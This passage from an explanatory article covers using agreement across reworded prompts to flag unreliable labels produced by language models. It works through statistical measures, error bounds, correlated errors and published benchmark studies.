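| C | inoffensive | inoffensive | offensive |
| D | inoffensive | inoffensive | inoffensive |

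Comparing answers within a row gives a score for one post. Posts B and C each have a pairwise agreement of one third, so a strict check would flag them. Comparing two columns gives a score for a pair of wordings. Liu defines this as

$$PAR_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(p_i(x) = p_j(x)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of data points, $p_i(x)$ is the label that prompt $i$ gives to data point $x$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. Wordings 1 and 2 agree on all four posts, but each agrees with wording 3 on only two. Both flags therefore come from wording 3, which the researcher should reread in case its meaning has drifted.

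The average over the four posts and the average over the three pairs of wordings are both two thirds. The two averages are always equal when no answers are missing, because they count the same matches. Liu also reports the standard deviation across pairs of wordings, which shows how much agreement varies from pair to pair.

An average score for a model or a prompt doesn't show which labels to distrust. Flouro and Chadwick tested the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B on 50 factual prompts, each in ten wordings. The mean agreement share was 0.44, but 10% of the prompts scored 0.8 or higher and 64% scored below 0.5.

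### When one label dominates

Suppose a model labels 40 of 1,000 posts as offensive under each of two wordings, and ten posts get that label under both. The labels differ on 60 posts, so pairwise agreement is high, at 94%, even though the labels match on only ten of the 70 posts labelled offensive under at least one wording.

The chance-corrected coefficients that researchers use for human annotators reveal this problem. Barrie and colleagues use one called Krippendorff's alpha:

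$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. In the example, $D_o$ is 0.06. Two answers drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.077, so alpha is only 0.22, much closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1). Fleiss' kappa, another common measure, gives almost the same result here:

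$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P$ is the observed pairwise agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), a study of moral dilemmas in many languages, uses Fleiss' kappa alongside raw pairwise agreement, which was 81% across five paraphrases.

Barrie and colleagues use an alpha of 0.8 as a rough sign of good stability, following a convention for human coders. It applies to a set of wordings over a whole data set and is not a threshold for flagging single data points. Expected agreement is one number for the whole data set, so correcting each post's pairwise agreement for chance leaves the posts in the same order. The same posts get flagged, provided the threshold is adjusted to match.

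### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that sounds sensible may still accept bad labels. Flouro and Chadwick asked a compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B to name the largest planet, wording the question ten different ways, and six times it answered that "the largest planet is the sun". A threshold of 0.6 would have accepted that answer.

The best guide is a random sample of the same data with gold labels. Suppose the researcher gets gold labels for 200 posts and runs the check on them with seven wordings. The results might look like this:

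| Matching answers required | Posts kept | Coverage | Wrong labels kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 120 | 60% | 6 | 5.0% |
| 6 of 7 | 160 | 80% | 14 | 8.8% |
| 5 of 7 | 184 | 92% | 22 | 12.0% |
| 4 of 7 | 200 | 100% | 30 | 15.0% |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives an error–coverage curve. If the curve is flat, flagging posts by agreement is no better than flagging them at random. In this example, raising the threshold lowers the error rate from 15% to 5% but excludes 40% of the posts. A researcher who can tolerate an error rate of 10% would require six matching answers.

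However, the sample is small enough that, with 14 errors in 160 posts, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 14%. The estimate is also probably slightly too low if the researcher chose the threshold because it did well on the same posts. Lyu and colleagues avoided this by tuning the threshold on one set of labelled data and testing it on another. A rare label also needs its own error rate, because a low overall rate can hide many mistakes on it.

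Farquhar and colleagues draw a similar curve, using accuracy instead of error, and summarise it by the area under it. The area is convenient for comparing methods, but it averages over many thresholds that a given researcher would never use. For someone who must keep at least 80% of the data, the error rates at 80% coverage are a better comparison.

### How many rephrasings to use, and what they cost

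With few rephrasings, only a few thresholds give different results. Three answers to a yes-or-no question can produce an agreement share of only 2/3 or 1, so thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 have the same effect. Five answers allow three possible shares, seven allow four and ten allow six. An odd number of answers also avoids ties between two labels.

More rephrasings also make it easier to detect an occasional contradiction. Suppose each wording has a 20% chance of producing the less common label for a certain post, independently of the others. The chance that all the answers agree is 52% with three wordings, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Answers to real wordings are not independent, so extra wordings probably help less than this. Requiring unanimity also becomes stricter with more wordings, and each new one could introduce meaning drift. Researchers who add wordings should therefore redraw the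 error–coverage curve.

Published studies give only rough guidance on how many times to ask. Lyu and colleagues found that three to five samples were a good choice on a tight budget and that the gains usually levelled off after 15 to 20, but they repeated the same prompt rather than rewording it. Errica and colleagues used 30 rephrasings, after observing that more made little difference to their results. They were measuring how sensitive models are to wording, so a label check may need fewer.

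If one answer costs $c$, asking with $k$ wordings costs $kc$ per data point, and each kept label costs $kc$ divided by coverage. With seven wordings and 80% coverage, each kept label costs 8.75 times as much as it would when asking once and keeping every label.

This is often affordable. Barrie and colleagues generated about 3.1 million labels with GPT-3.5 Turbo for $158 at August 2025 prices, or about five cents per thousand. Longer texts cost more to label, with a thousand labels costing about two cents for politicians' tweets and 24 cents for news articles. At the rate for tweets, labelling 1,000 football posts with seven wordings would cost about 14 cents.

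These figures assume that each answer is a single token (a word or word fragment, the unit companies charge for). A model that reasons before answering costs more. Barrie and colleagues list a GPT-4o price of $10 per million output tokens. At that price, 500 tokens of reasoning per answer would add $35 to the cost of the same 7,000 answers.

A researcher can check whether a prompt is stable by testing a small part of the data. Barrie and colleagues recovered the basic trends for most of their data sets from 2% of the labels, for about $3. Flagging individual data points costs more because each one needs its own set of answers, but the researcher can sometimes stop early. If the rule requires six matching answers out of seven, a post with two answers for each label after four questions can no longer pass, so the researcher can flag it without asking the other three.

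## Why contradictory answers point to error

Extra queries are useful only if contradictory answers are related to error. Part of this relationship is logical, since contradictory answers to a question with one correct label can't all be right, as in the football example. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of reasoning to estimate accuracy without gold labels. When predictions break a logical rule, such as "no item belongs to both categories", at least one of them is wrong. The paper combines this with the idea that classifiers are more likely to be correct when they agree, which is a claim about probability and may not hold.

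### What disagreement proves

Suppose a data point has ten answers and the most common label accounts for seven of them. Whatever the correct label is, it can't match more than seven answers, so at least three are wrong. In general, the share of wrong answers is at least one minus the agreement share. Averaging over all the data points gives

$$\text{average error across wordings} \;\ge\; 1 - \text{average agreement share}$$

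With two wordings, the agreement share is 1 when the answers match and 1/2 when they don't, so the average error is at least half the disagreement rate. If the answers differ on 200 of 1,000 posts, at least 200 of the 2,000 answers, or 10%, are wrong. The bound can be high for a weak model. The tiny model that Flouro and Chadwick tested had a mean agreement share of 0.44, so at least 56% of its answers were wrong if the rephrasings kept the question's meaning and the program matched the answers correctly.

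This is a bound on the average across wordings, and it doesn't show how the errors are divided among them. One wording might be right on every post and the other wrong on all 200. The bound also doesn't apply to the check's final label. If seven answers split six to one, at least one is wrong, but the majority label may still be correct.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives a similar limit for human annotators. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average pairwise agreement, where the average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. For two annotators who agree on 80% of items, this limit is about 95%. Simple counting gives a limit of 90% without that assumption, and the limit from counting is never higher than the square-root limit.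 The square-root limit is useful when a researcher has only the published agreement rates, not the individual answers.

### Why agreement proves much less

A model that answers "inoffensive" for every post gives the same answer however the question is rephrased, but it is wrong about every offensive post. Agreement therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate, even though disagreement puts a lower limit on it.

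With two labels, a lemma in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) shows exactly what is missing:

$$\text{average error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{disagreement rate} + \text{rate at which both answers are wrong}$$

The researcher can measure the disagreement rate without gold labels, but not the rate at which both answers are wrong. If two wordings disagree on 20% of posts, their average error could be anywhere from 10%, if all the matching answers are right, to 90%, if they are all wrong. Liu found that even some low-accuracy wordings matched other wordings on up to 71% of items.

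Agreement guarantees a level of accuracy only under an assumption about how errors overlap. Xu and colleagues prove that the agreement rate between two sources of labels is a lower limit on the accuracy of the second if, whenever the first is wrong, the second is more likely to give the correct label than any particular wrong one. With two possible labels, the second wording must therefore correct more than half of the first wording's mistakes. If it corrects exactly half, the agreement rate equals the second wording's accuracy, which follows from an identity in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021). If it corrects fewer than half, the agreement rate is higher than the second wording's accuracy.

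Xu and colleagues used their result to compare a model's labels with combined human labels, which have quite different origins. The assumption is much harder to defend for two wordings of a question sent to the same model, because a model that mislabels a post once will often mislabel it again.

### What a flag says about one label

A researcher usually wants to know how likely a label is to be wrong when its answers agree and when they disagree. This depends on how often correct labels and wrong labels are each unanimous. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 labels are correct, and 90% of the correct ones are unanimous. The check keeps unanimous labels and flags the rest. The table compares the results when 40% and when 80% of the wrong labels are also unanimous.

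| | 40% of wrong labels unanimous | 80% of wrong labels unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels kept | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong labels kept | 80 | 160 |
| Accuracy of kept labels | 90% | 82% |
| Correct labels flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 120 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are errors | 60% | 33% |

Without a check, 80% of the labels are correct. In the first case, 90% of the labels kept after the check are correct, and most of the flagged labels are wrong. In the second, the kept labels are barely more accurate than unchecked ones, and two out of three flagged labels are actually correct.

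The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow with odds. Before the check, the odds that a label is correct are 800 to 200, or 4. Unanimity multiplies them by the ratio of the two unanimity rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{unanimous})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{unanimous})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{unanimous}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{unanimous}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

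In the first case, the odds become 4 × 0.9/0.4 = 9, or a probability of 90%. In the second, they become 4 × 0.9/0.8 = 4.5, or about 82%. If correct and wrong labels were unanimous equally often, the ratio would be 1 and unanimity would not change the odds. If wrong labels were unanimous more often than correct ones, flagged labels would be more likely to be correct than unflagged ones.

The check's usefulness therefore depends on the gap between the two rates, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. For a check that only keeps or flags labels, the AUROC is one half plus half the gap, or 0.75 and 0.55 here. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that a similar gap mattered when they asked models ten times whether a proposed answer matched a reference. Their method separated correct from incorrect answers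 with an average AUROC of 0.96 when a model's acceptance rates for the two differed by more than 0.8, but it did no better than guessing when the rates differed by less than 0.2.

The share of flags that are errors also depends on how accurate the labels are. Suppose a better model labels 1,000 items and gets 98% right, and the unanimity rates are still 90% for correct labels and 40% for wrong ones. The check then flags 98 correct labels and 12 wrong ones, so only 11% of flags are errors.

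### Why wrong answers might be less stable

We have not yet explained why wrong labels should be unanimous less often than correct ones. Yang and colleagues explain geometrically why some answers change. A language model turns a question into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. When there are two possible labels, A and B, the last step of the network acts like a boundary, with points on one side producing A and points on the other producing B. Rewording the question moves the point slightly. Some wordings move it across the boundary and change the answer if it starts close, whereas a point that starts far away gives the same answer for every wording.

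Let $m$ be the score that shows how far the average point lies on A's side of the boundary. The model's own probability for A at that point is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. A rephrasing adds a random shift $\epsilon$ to the score, and the model answers A whenever $m+\epsilon$ is above zero. If the shifts follow the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, then

$$P(\text{answer A}) = P(\epsilon > -m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

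The expected share of rephrasings that produce A equals the model's own probability for A. With a score of 1, both are 73%, and seven independently drawn rephrasings would all agree only about 11% of the time. With a score of 3, both are 95%, and all seven would agree about 71% of the time.

Yang and colleagues state the result as their Proposition 3.1:

$$p_A(x) = p(A \mid z_{\text{mean}}, f)$$

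The chance that a random rephrasing of question $x$ produces A, the most common answer, is related to the probability that the final layer of the model $f$ gives to A at $z_{\text{mean}}$, the average position of the rephrasings. Anyone can estimate the first probability by counting answers, which is useful because companies often hide the model's internal probabilities.

The result assumes that the model always gives its most probable answer, so each wording has one fixed answer. It also assumes that the shifts are centred on zero and that their spread, or scale, is exactly 1. The proof covers only two classes, but Yang and colleagues expect the result to remain informative with more classes if two of them are much more probable than the rest.

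The assumption about the shifts was tested on Mistral-7B, where their distribution was often close to logistic. The scale of the shifts is a bigger problem, because the researcher doesn't normally know it. Suppose the model's score for answer A is 2, which means its own probability for A is 88%. If mild rewording produces shifts with a scale of 0.5, about 98% of the answers will be A. If heavy rewording produces a scale of 2, only about 73% will be. The share of answers that agree therefore depends on how heavily the question is reworded as well as on the model's confidence.

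A second proposition adds the randomness of repeated sampling. When both kinds of shift are present, Yang and colleagues approximate the result as

$$p_A(x) \approx 0.5 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{s_{\text{sampling}}^2+s_{\text{rephrase}}^2}}\,\big(p(A\mid z_{\text{mean}},f)-0.5\big)$$

where the two $s$ terms are the scales of the shifts. Once the combined scale exceeds 1, more randomness of either kind brings the agreement share closer to one half. This can be helpful if the model is overconfident.

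Even if every assumption holds, the proposition only recovers the model's confidence and contains no term for the correct label. A question can lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, and then the model will be confident and its answers will agree, but they will all be wrong. Agreement indicates correctness only if the model's confidence does, which has to be tested. On one set of science questions, Mistral-7B's own probabilities differed from its accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average.

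Wu and colleagues use logic to reach a similar position. They describe a model's knowledge as a mixture of possible worlds, each with its own list of true and false statements and its own probability. In one world, Paris is in France and France is in Europe; in a less probable world, one of those statements is false. The model strongly supports an answer that follows from the prompt in nearly all the worlds. Wu and colleagues can't measure these probabilities directly, so they treat different contexts as samples from different worlds and check whether the answer stays the same. However, because the worlds represent the model's own knowledge, the same falsehood can appear in all of them.

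A small set of gold labels can help connect agreement to the truth. *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues, 2024) uses such a set to weight several equivalent prompts, then combines the model's probabilities using those weights. The paper shows that this method gives a lower bound on the model's expected error. Like the bound from counting disagreements, it sets a minimum for the error but no maximum.

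### Why ten answers are not ten opinions

If ten independent people, each right 80% of the time, all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the chance that they are all wrong is about one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to ten matching answers from a model if those answers tend to be wrong on the same data points.

Statisticians describe this overlap by the correlation $\rho$ between the correctness of two answers, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Suppose each of $k$ answers is right with probability $p$, and every pair has the same correlation. An appendix to *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the fraction that are right by adding $k$ variances of $p(1-p)$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho p(1-p)$, then dividing by $k^2$:

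$$\text{variance} = \frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent answers would give only $p(1-p)/k$. The $k$ correlated answers therefore have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, ten answers are worth 1.8 independent ones. Adding more answers cannot raise this number above $1/\rho$, which is 2 here.

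This can happen even if the answers don't influence one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) explain in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that it is enough for some items to be harder than others. Suppose a model answers in separate conversations and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 800 easy posts but only a 20% chance on each of 200 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, as in the example of the ten people, but the correlation between its answers is 0.56. With ten answers per post, about 479 posts would be unanimously right and about 21 unanimously wrong, so the error rate among unanimous labels would be about 4% rather than one in a million.

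Collecting more answers won't correct the labels of the hard posts either, because it only makes clearer which answer the model gives most often, and on those posts that answer is wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw this when they sent identical prompts to 13 open models up to 30 times. They estimated that even an unlimited number of votes would raise accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task. In many cases the correct answer was among the 30 but wasn't the most common one. Most of the models had to answer before explaining. The two that reasoned first gave less correlated answers and gained more from voting (7.2 and 2.8 points).

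Zhang and Martinez measured correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings from the same model on the easier part of their data, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard statistical model that treats the ratings as independent made the estimates look far more precise than they were, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the true value in all 42 settings.

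These two studies repeated the same prompt, so their figures don't apply directly to rephrasings. Rewording should reduce the correlation at least a little, because it can expose errors that come from one phrasing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model graded 20 responses twice with the same prompt and gave identical scores. Its reliability was a perfect 1.000, but any model that repeated its scores would have got the same result, however bad the scores were. Varying the phrasing can still be informative in such a case, although estimates from only three phrasings were imprecise.

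*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that votes from twelve different prompts were less correlated than votes from twelve runs of the best single prompt. This evidence is less direct because the twelve prompts asked about different aspects of a proof and did not just rephrase one question.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had five models judge which of two responses was better, using one style of prompt that asked for a direct choice and another that asked for a separate score from 1 to 5 for each response. Across the ten combinations of model and prompt, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, so the ten sets of answers provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. A model's errors under its two prompts were slightly less correlated than the errors of different models on one data set, but considerably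 more correlated on another. Changing the prompt may therefore add as much new evidence as changing the model in some tasks, but much less in others.

Even different models' errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families provided only about two independent votes on a language task. Their unanimous labels were correct 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Researchers therefore shouldn't estimate the reliability of unanimous labels by multiplying error rates, whether the answers come from several models or several wordings.

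## How well agreement predicts correct answers on benchmark questions

A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key, which developers use to compare models. Nobody needs a model to label these questions, but researchers can use the key to test whether answers that stay the same when the question is reworded are more often right.

### How often wording changes the answer

Faghih and colleagues took questions from four benchmarks: TruthfulQA, GSM8K, SimpleQA (short factual questions that are hard for most models) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems). They also used the first two to check their rephrasings. They asked 13 models each question in its original wording and in the rephrasings that passed their filters. The models always picked the most probable next word.

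Average accuracy barely moved. It usually stayed within five percentage points of the accuracy on the original wording, and the largest change was 7.3 points. Individual questions were much less stable. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority vote | Questions where the vote changed the grade | Questions with conflicting grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
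| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, the vote changed 11.3% of GPT-4.1's initially correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 7.2% of the others. These changes lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and raised it by 4.4, so overall accuracy barely changed. Weaker models were even less stable. For Qwen3 0.6B, the vote changed the grade on 23% of MATH-500 questions, and nearly 48% of GSM8K problems received conflicting grades.

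On the two factual benchmarks, the team compared the grades "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted" rather than the answers themselves. If a model answers Lyon to one wording and Marseille to another, and both are wrong, the two replies count as agreeing. A label check has no answer key and would count them as a contradiction, so it would flag more questions than these figures suggest. On GSM8K, the team also tried counting different wrong numbers as different answers. This lowered the average agreement share from 88% to 78% for Llama-3 8B, but only from 95% to 94% for GPT-4.1.

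Larger models in the Qwen3 family changed their answers less. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, step-by-step reasoning at least halved the rate of changed grades for five of the six Qwen3 models and nearly halved it for the sixth. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning raised the rate for four of the six. This may be because reasoning can correct arithmetic mistakes but can't supply facts the model never learned.

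All 13 models predate 2026. Today's best models are far stronger and probably contradict themselves less often on questions like these, but the study can't show by how much.

### Majority votes rarely improved the answers

Across 13 models and four benchmarks, the majority vote was less accurate than the answer to the original wording in 39 of 52 cases, more accurate in eight and equal in five. This is evidence against using rephrasing to correct labels as well as check them.

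Changes in meaning during rephrasing probably explain part of this result. When the team also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K rephrasing, the vote raised accuracy for seven of the 13 models, compared with two under the original filter alone. The share of questions on which the vote changed GPT-4.1-mini's grade fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, so about half of that model's apparent instability on these problems may have come from imperfect rephrasings.

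Familiarity with the original wording may also affect the results. Popular benchmarks are widely available online, so a model may have seen the exact question in training and lose that advantage when the wording changes. Faghih and colleagues doubt that familiarity fully explains the results, because models also get many questions right only after rewording. Still, researchers have reason to expect somewhat different results on their own unpublished data.

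The team also had each model write several versions of the question and then give a single answer using all of them. On SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but mostly because the models declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. An increase in errors that large makes the method a poor choice for collecting labels. The method also produces only one answer per question, so there are no separate answers to compare.

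### Were the unstable answers the wrong ones?

A check can be useful even if voting isn't, provided that conflicts occur more often where the original answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1 they did:

| Benchmark | Conflict rate when the original answer was right | Conflict rate when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 33.9% | 42.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 22.7% | 54.2% |
| GSM8K | 25.9% | 36.2% |
| MATH-500 | 8.1% | 37.5% |

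These rates don't average to the overall conflict rates in the previous table. On TruthfulQA, they imply an overall rate of 30%, compared with 21% in that table, perhaps because they include the original wording as one of the set. The comparison between the two columns is more informative than the exact rates. The last row is based on only about eight wrong answers.

If a researcher kept GPT-4.1's original answer on TruthfulQA only when no wording produced a different grade, about 70% of the answers would remain, and accuracy would rise from 76% to about 84%. About 43% of the answers flagged for disagreement would be wrong or missing, compared with 24% of all answers, but more than half of the flagged answers would be correct.

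Most models showed the opposite result on SimpleQA. Of the 12 that got any questions right, ten had a higher conflict rate when the original answer was right. GPT-4o's conflict rate was 60% for right answers and 41% for the rest.

This result could come from the grading rather than from a failure of agreement checks in general. A model that names a different wrong city every time is always graded "incorrect", and one that always declines is always graded "not attempted", so both count as stable. The few questions a model gets right are often at the edge of its knowledge, where rewording the question easily stops it from answering correctly. Comparing the answers themselves would catch the model that kept changing cities, but it would still pass the one that kept declining unless the researcher treated refusals as missing labels.

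### Early experiments gained in ranking and lost in accuracy

In 2023, Portillo Wightman and colleagues tested agreement across prompts on ten multiple-choice data sets with three models, T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3. They added prompts written by a language model to those written by people, since more prompts allow finer steps in confidence. The scores were better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer under a single prompt. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues used contradictions between answers to rephrased questions to detect questions that a model can't answer reliably.

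Yang and colleagues measured both the benefit and the damage. They asked three small models multiple-choice science questions, once in the original wording and then in ten rephrasings, and took the most common answer to the rephrasings. The table gives their results for expansion, the kind of rewording that adds detail, on a hard set called ARC-Challenge:

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, ten rephrasings | AUROC, ten rephrasings | Brier score, original wording | Brier score, ten rephrasings |
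|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74.2% | 60.2% | 0.847 | 0.517 | 0.509 |
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3% | 37.3% | 0.687 | 1.034 | 0.778 |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.8% | 44.1% | 0.784 | 0.983 | 0.715 |

Without rephrasing, the AUROC is 0.5 by construction. A single answer comes with no score, so the team gave every answer a confidence of 100%, which made every comparison between a right and a wrong answer a tie. The rise from 0.5 to 0.847 therefore shows that agreement helps predict which answers are correct, but it doesn't show that agreement predicts this better than a serious alternative method would.

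The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence. It is the sum, over all the answer options, of the squared difference between the probability the method gives an option and its true value, which is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it isn't. The score is 0 for full confidence in the right answer and 2 for full confidence in a wrong one. The two Llama models improved considerably by this measure. Mistral-7B hardly improved, because a 14-point loss in accuracy offset nearly all the gain from better confidence scores. On an easier set, ARC-Easy, its Brier score got worse, from 0.269 to 0.310.

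The high AUROC also makes the method look better than it is, because rephrasing can cause errors that the agreement score then detects. For example, a rephrasing might garble a question that the model had answered correctly, so that the answers scatter and the majority answer is wrong. The low agreement then correctly marks the majority answer as doubtful, and AUROC counts this as a success.

A label check can avoid the problem by keeping the answer to the original wording as the label and using the rephrasings only to decide whether to flag it. The experiments don't show the AUROC under that rule, but I expect it would be below 0.847 for Mistral-7B.

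As the number of rephrasings rose towards ten, AUROC improved but accuracy fell, and the Brier score was best at about five.

### Rephrasing against repeated sampling

Repeated sampling is the natural alternative to rephrasing, because it takes the same compute per answer and nobody has to write or check rephrasings. Yang and colleagues tested it by having the models draw each next word at random from the 40 most probable. On ARC-Challenge, it gave Mistral-7B an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.847 for rephrasing by expansion. Mistral-7B assigned very high probabilities to its answers, so identical prompts presumably produced too little disagreement to be useful. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-13B, at 0.753 for repeated sampling and 0.784 for expansion.

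The team also combined rewording with random sampling. For Mistral-7B, every kind of rewording then had a higher AUROC than repeated sampling alone on all three question sets, but for Llama-2-13B every kind had a lower AUROC. Rewording seems to help most when a model is so confident that its answers would not vary without it.

Wu and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with 16 models and six benchmarks. They counted a question as correct if the model got it right in at least half of its attempts. These are the average AUROCs:

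| Benchmark | Repeated sampling | Rephrasing | Added neutral sentence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (computer code) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 | 0.542 |
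| MMLU statistics (multiple choice) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 | 0.496 |

Rephrasing has a slightly lower AUROC than repeated sampling in every row. However, the paper describes no test of whether the rephrasings kept the meaning of the questions, and changes in meaning may have lowered the AUROC. The results therefore compare repeated sampling with unfiltered rephrasing at best.

The results for individual models raise a more serious doubt. On SVAMP, the AUROC for repeated sampling ranges from 0.769 to 0.953 across the 16 models, but the AUROC for rephrasing is exactly 0.020 lower for every model. On HumanEval and SimpleQA, a model's four performance measures all worsen or all improve with rephrasing by the same amount, to within rounding (about 0.034 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on HumanEval). For almost every model, the differences between the two methods on FActScore are the same as those on MMLU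 statistics.

Separate experiments would not normally produce such regular differences, and Wu and colleagues don't explain them. Some of the rephrasing figures may be adjusted copies of other results. Until someone explains the pattern, it would be unwise to treat the table as six independent findings that rephrasing performs worse.

There is no such pattern within either multiple-choice benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, rephrasing had a lower AUROC than repeated sampling for ten models and a higher one for five, with one tie. On MMLU statistics, it was lower for 14 and higher for two. This is modest evidence against unfiltered rephrasing on multiple-choice questions, and it conflicts with what Yang and colleagues found for Mistral-7B. Neither method is a safe default. A researcher with a small set of gold labels can test both on it, and if they do equally well, repeated sampling is less work.

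### Why an added sentence might do better

Adding a neutral sentence gave the highest average AUROC on every benchmark. Wu and colleagues compare the answers to the plain question with those given after the added sentence. Let $p_a$ be the share of plain answers that give label $a$, and $q_a$ the share after a sentence has been added. With fixed labels and many answers, their score is approximately

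$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a-q_a)^2$$

If "offensive" makes up 80% of the plain answers but only 50% of the answers after the added sentence, the two differences are 0.3 and −0.3, and the score is 0.91. If the percentages don't change, the score is 1.

Under this formula, a model that splits its answers evenly between "offensive" and "inoffensive" in both conditions scores 1, the same as a model that gives one answer every time. The score reflects only the shift in answers between conditions. It does not reflect variation within each condition, which repeated sampling would reveal.

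Wu and colleagues also tested a simpler score, the chance that a random plain answer matches a random answer given after an added sentence:

$$\sum_a p_a q_a$$

The indecisive model now scores 0.5 and the decisive one scores 1. On SimpleQA, the simpler score had a lower AUROC than the original (0.813 against 0.823) but slightly better calibration. The simpler score looks like the safer choice for checking labels.

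On SimpleQA, adding sentences written by the small model Qwen3-8B gave an AUROC of 0.833, a little above the 0.823 from GPT-4.1's sentences. Adding random snippets of web text gave 0.801, still above repeated sampling. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adding any text, whatever it says.

The method needs 60 answers per question, and the paper doesn't say how many the other methods used, so part of its advantage could come from using more answers. For GPT-4.1, repeated sampling had a higher AUROC than this method on SimpleQA, HumanEval and FActScore.

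### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The alternative that takes the least computation is to ask the model how sure it is. Wu and colleagues asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. The average AUROC was between 0.490 and 0.542 on every benchmark, which is close to guessing. GPT-4's stated confidence was more useful on the medical questions mentioned earlier, with an AUROC of 0.71, but agreement did better there too.

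Stated confidence can score better on calibration than repeated sampling and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 22 for repeated sampling. But a model whose stated confidence is always 95% and whose accuracy is 76% would also have a gap of 19 points, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. On SimpleQA, where the models were usually wrong, the gap for stated confidence grew to 78 points.

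Agreement across repeated samples separated correct from incorrect SimpleQA answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.792, but the agreement scores differed from accuracy by 39 percentage points on average. A researcher could use such scores to decide which answers to inspect first, but not as probabilities of being right.

Token probabilities are the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words or symbols, such as the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question. Yang and colleagues compared them with the best kind of rephrasing for each of three models on each of three question sets. Rephrasing had the higher AUROC in all nine cases, but it had lower accuracy in eight and a worse Brier score in seven. The team had picked the best kind of rephrasing using the same results, which biases the comparison towards rephrasing. Where token probabilities are available, they are therefore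 a strong alternative, and they need only one query instead of several.

### What an AUROC of 0.55 or 0.84 is good for

Rephrasing had an AUROC of about 0.55 on MMLU statistics, and about 0.84 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge. Both are above 0.5, but they call for different uses. Suppose a model labels 1,000 items, 200 of them wrongly, and the researcher can afford to have people inspect the 200 items with the lowest agreement. If the scores of right and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width, the results would be roughly as follows:

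| AUROC of the score | Errors among the 200 inspected | Errors among the other 800 | Error rate of the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random choice) | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 48 | 152 | 19% |
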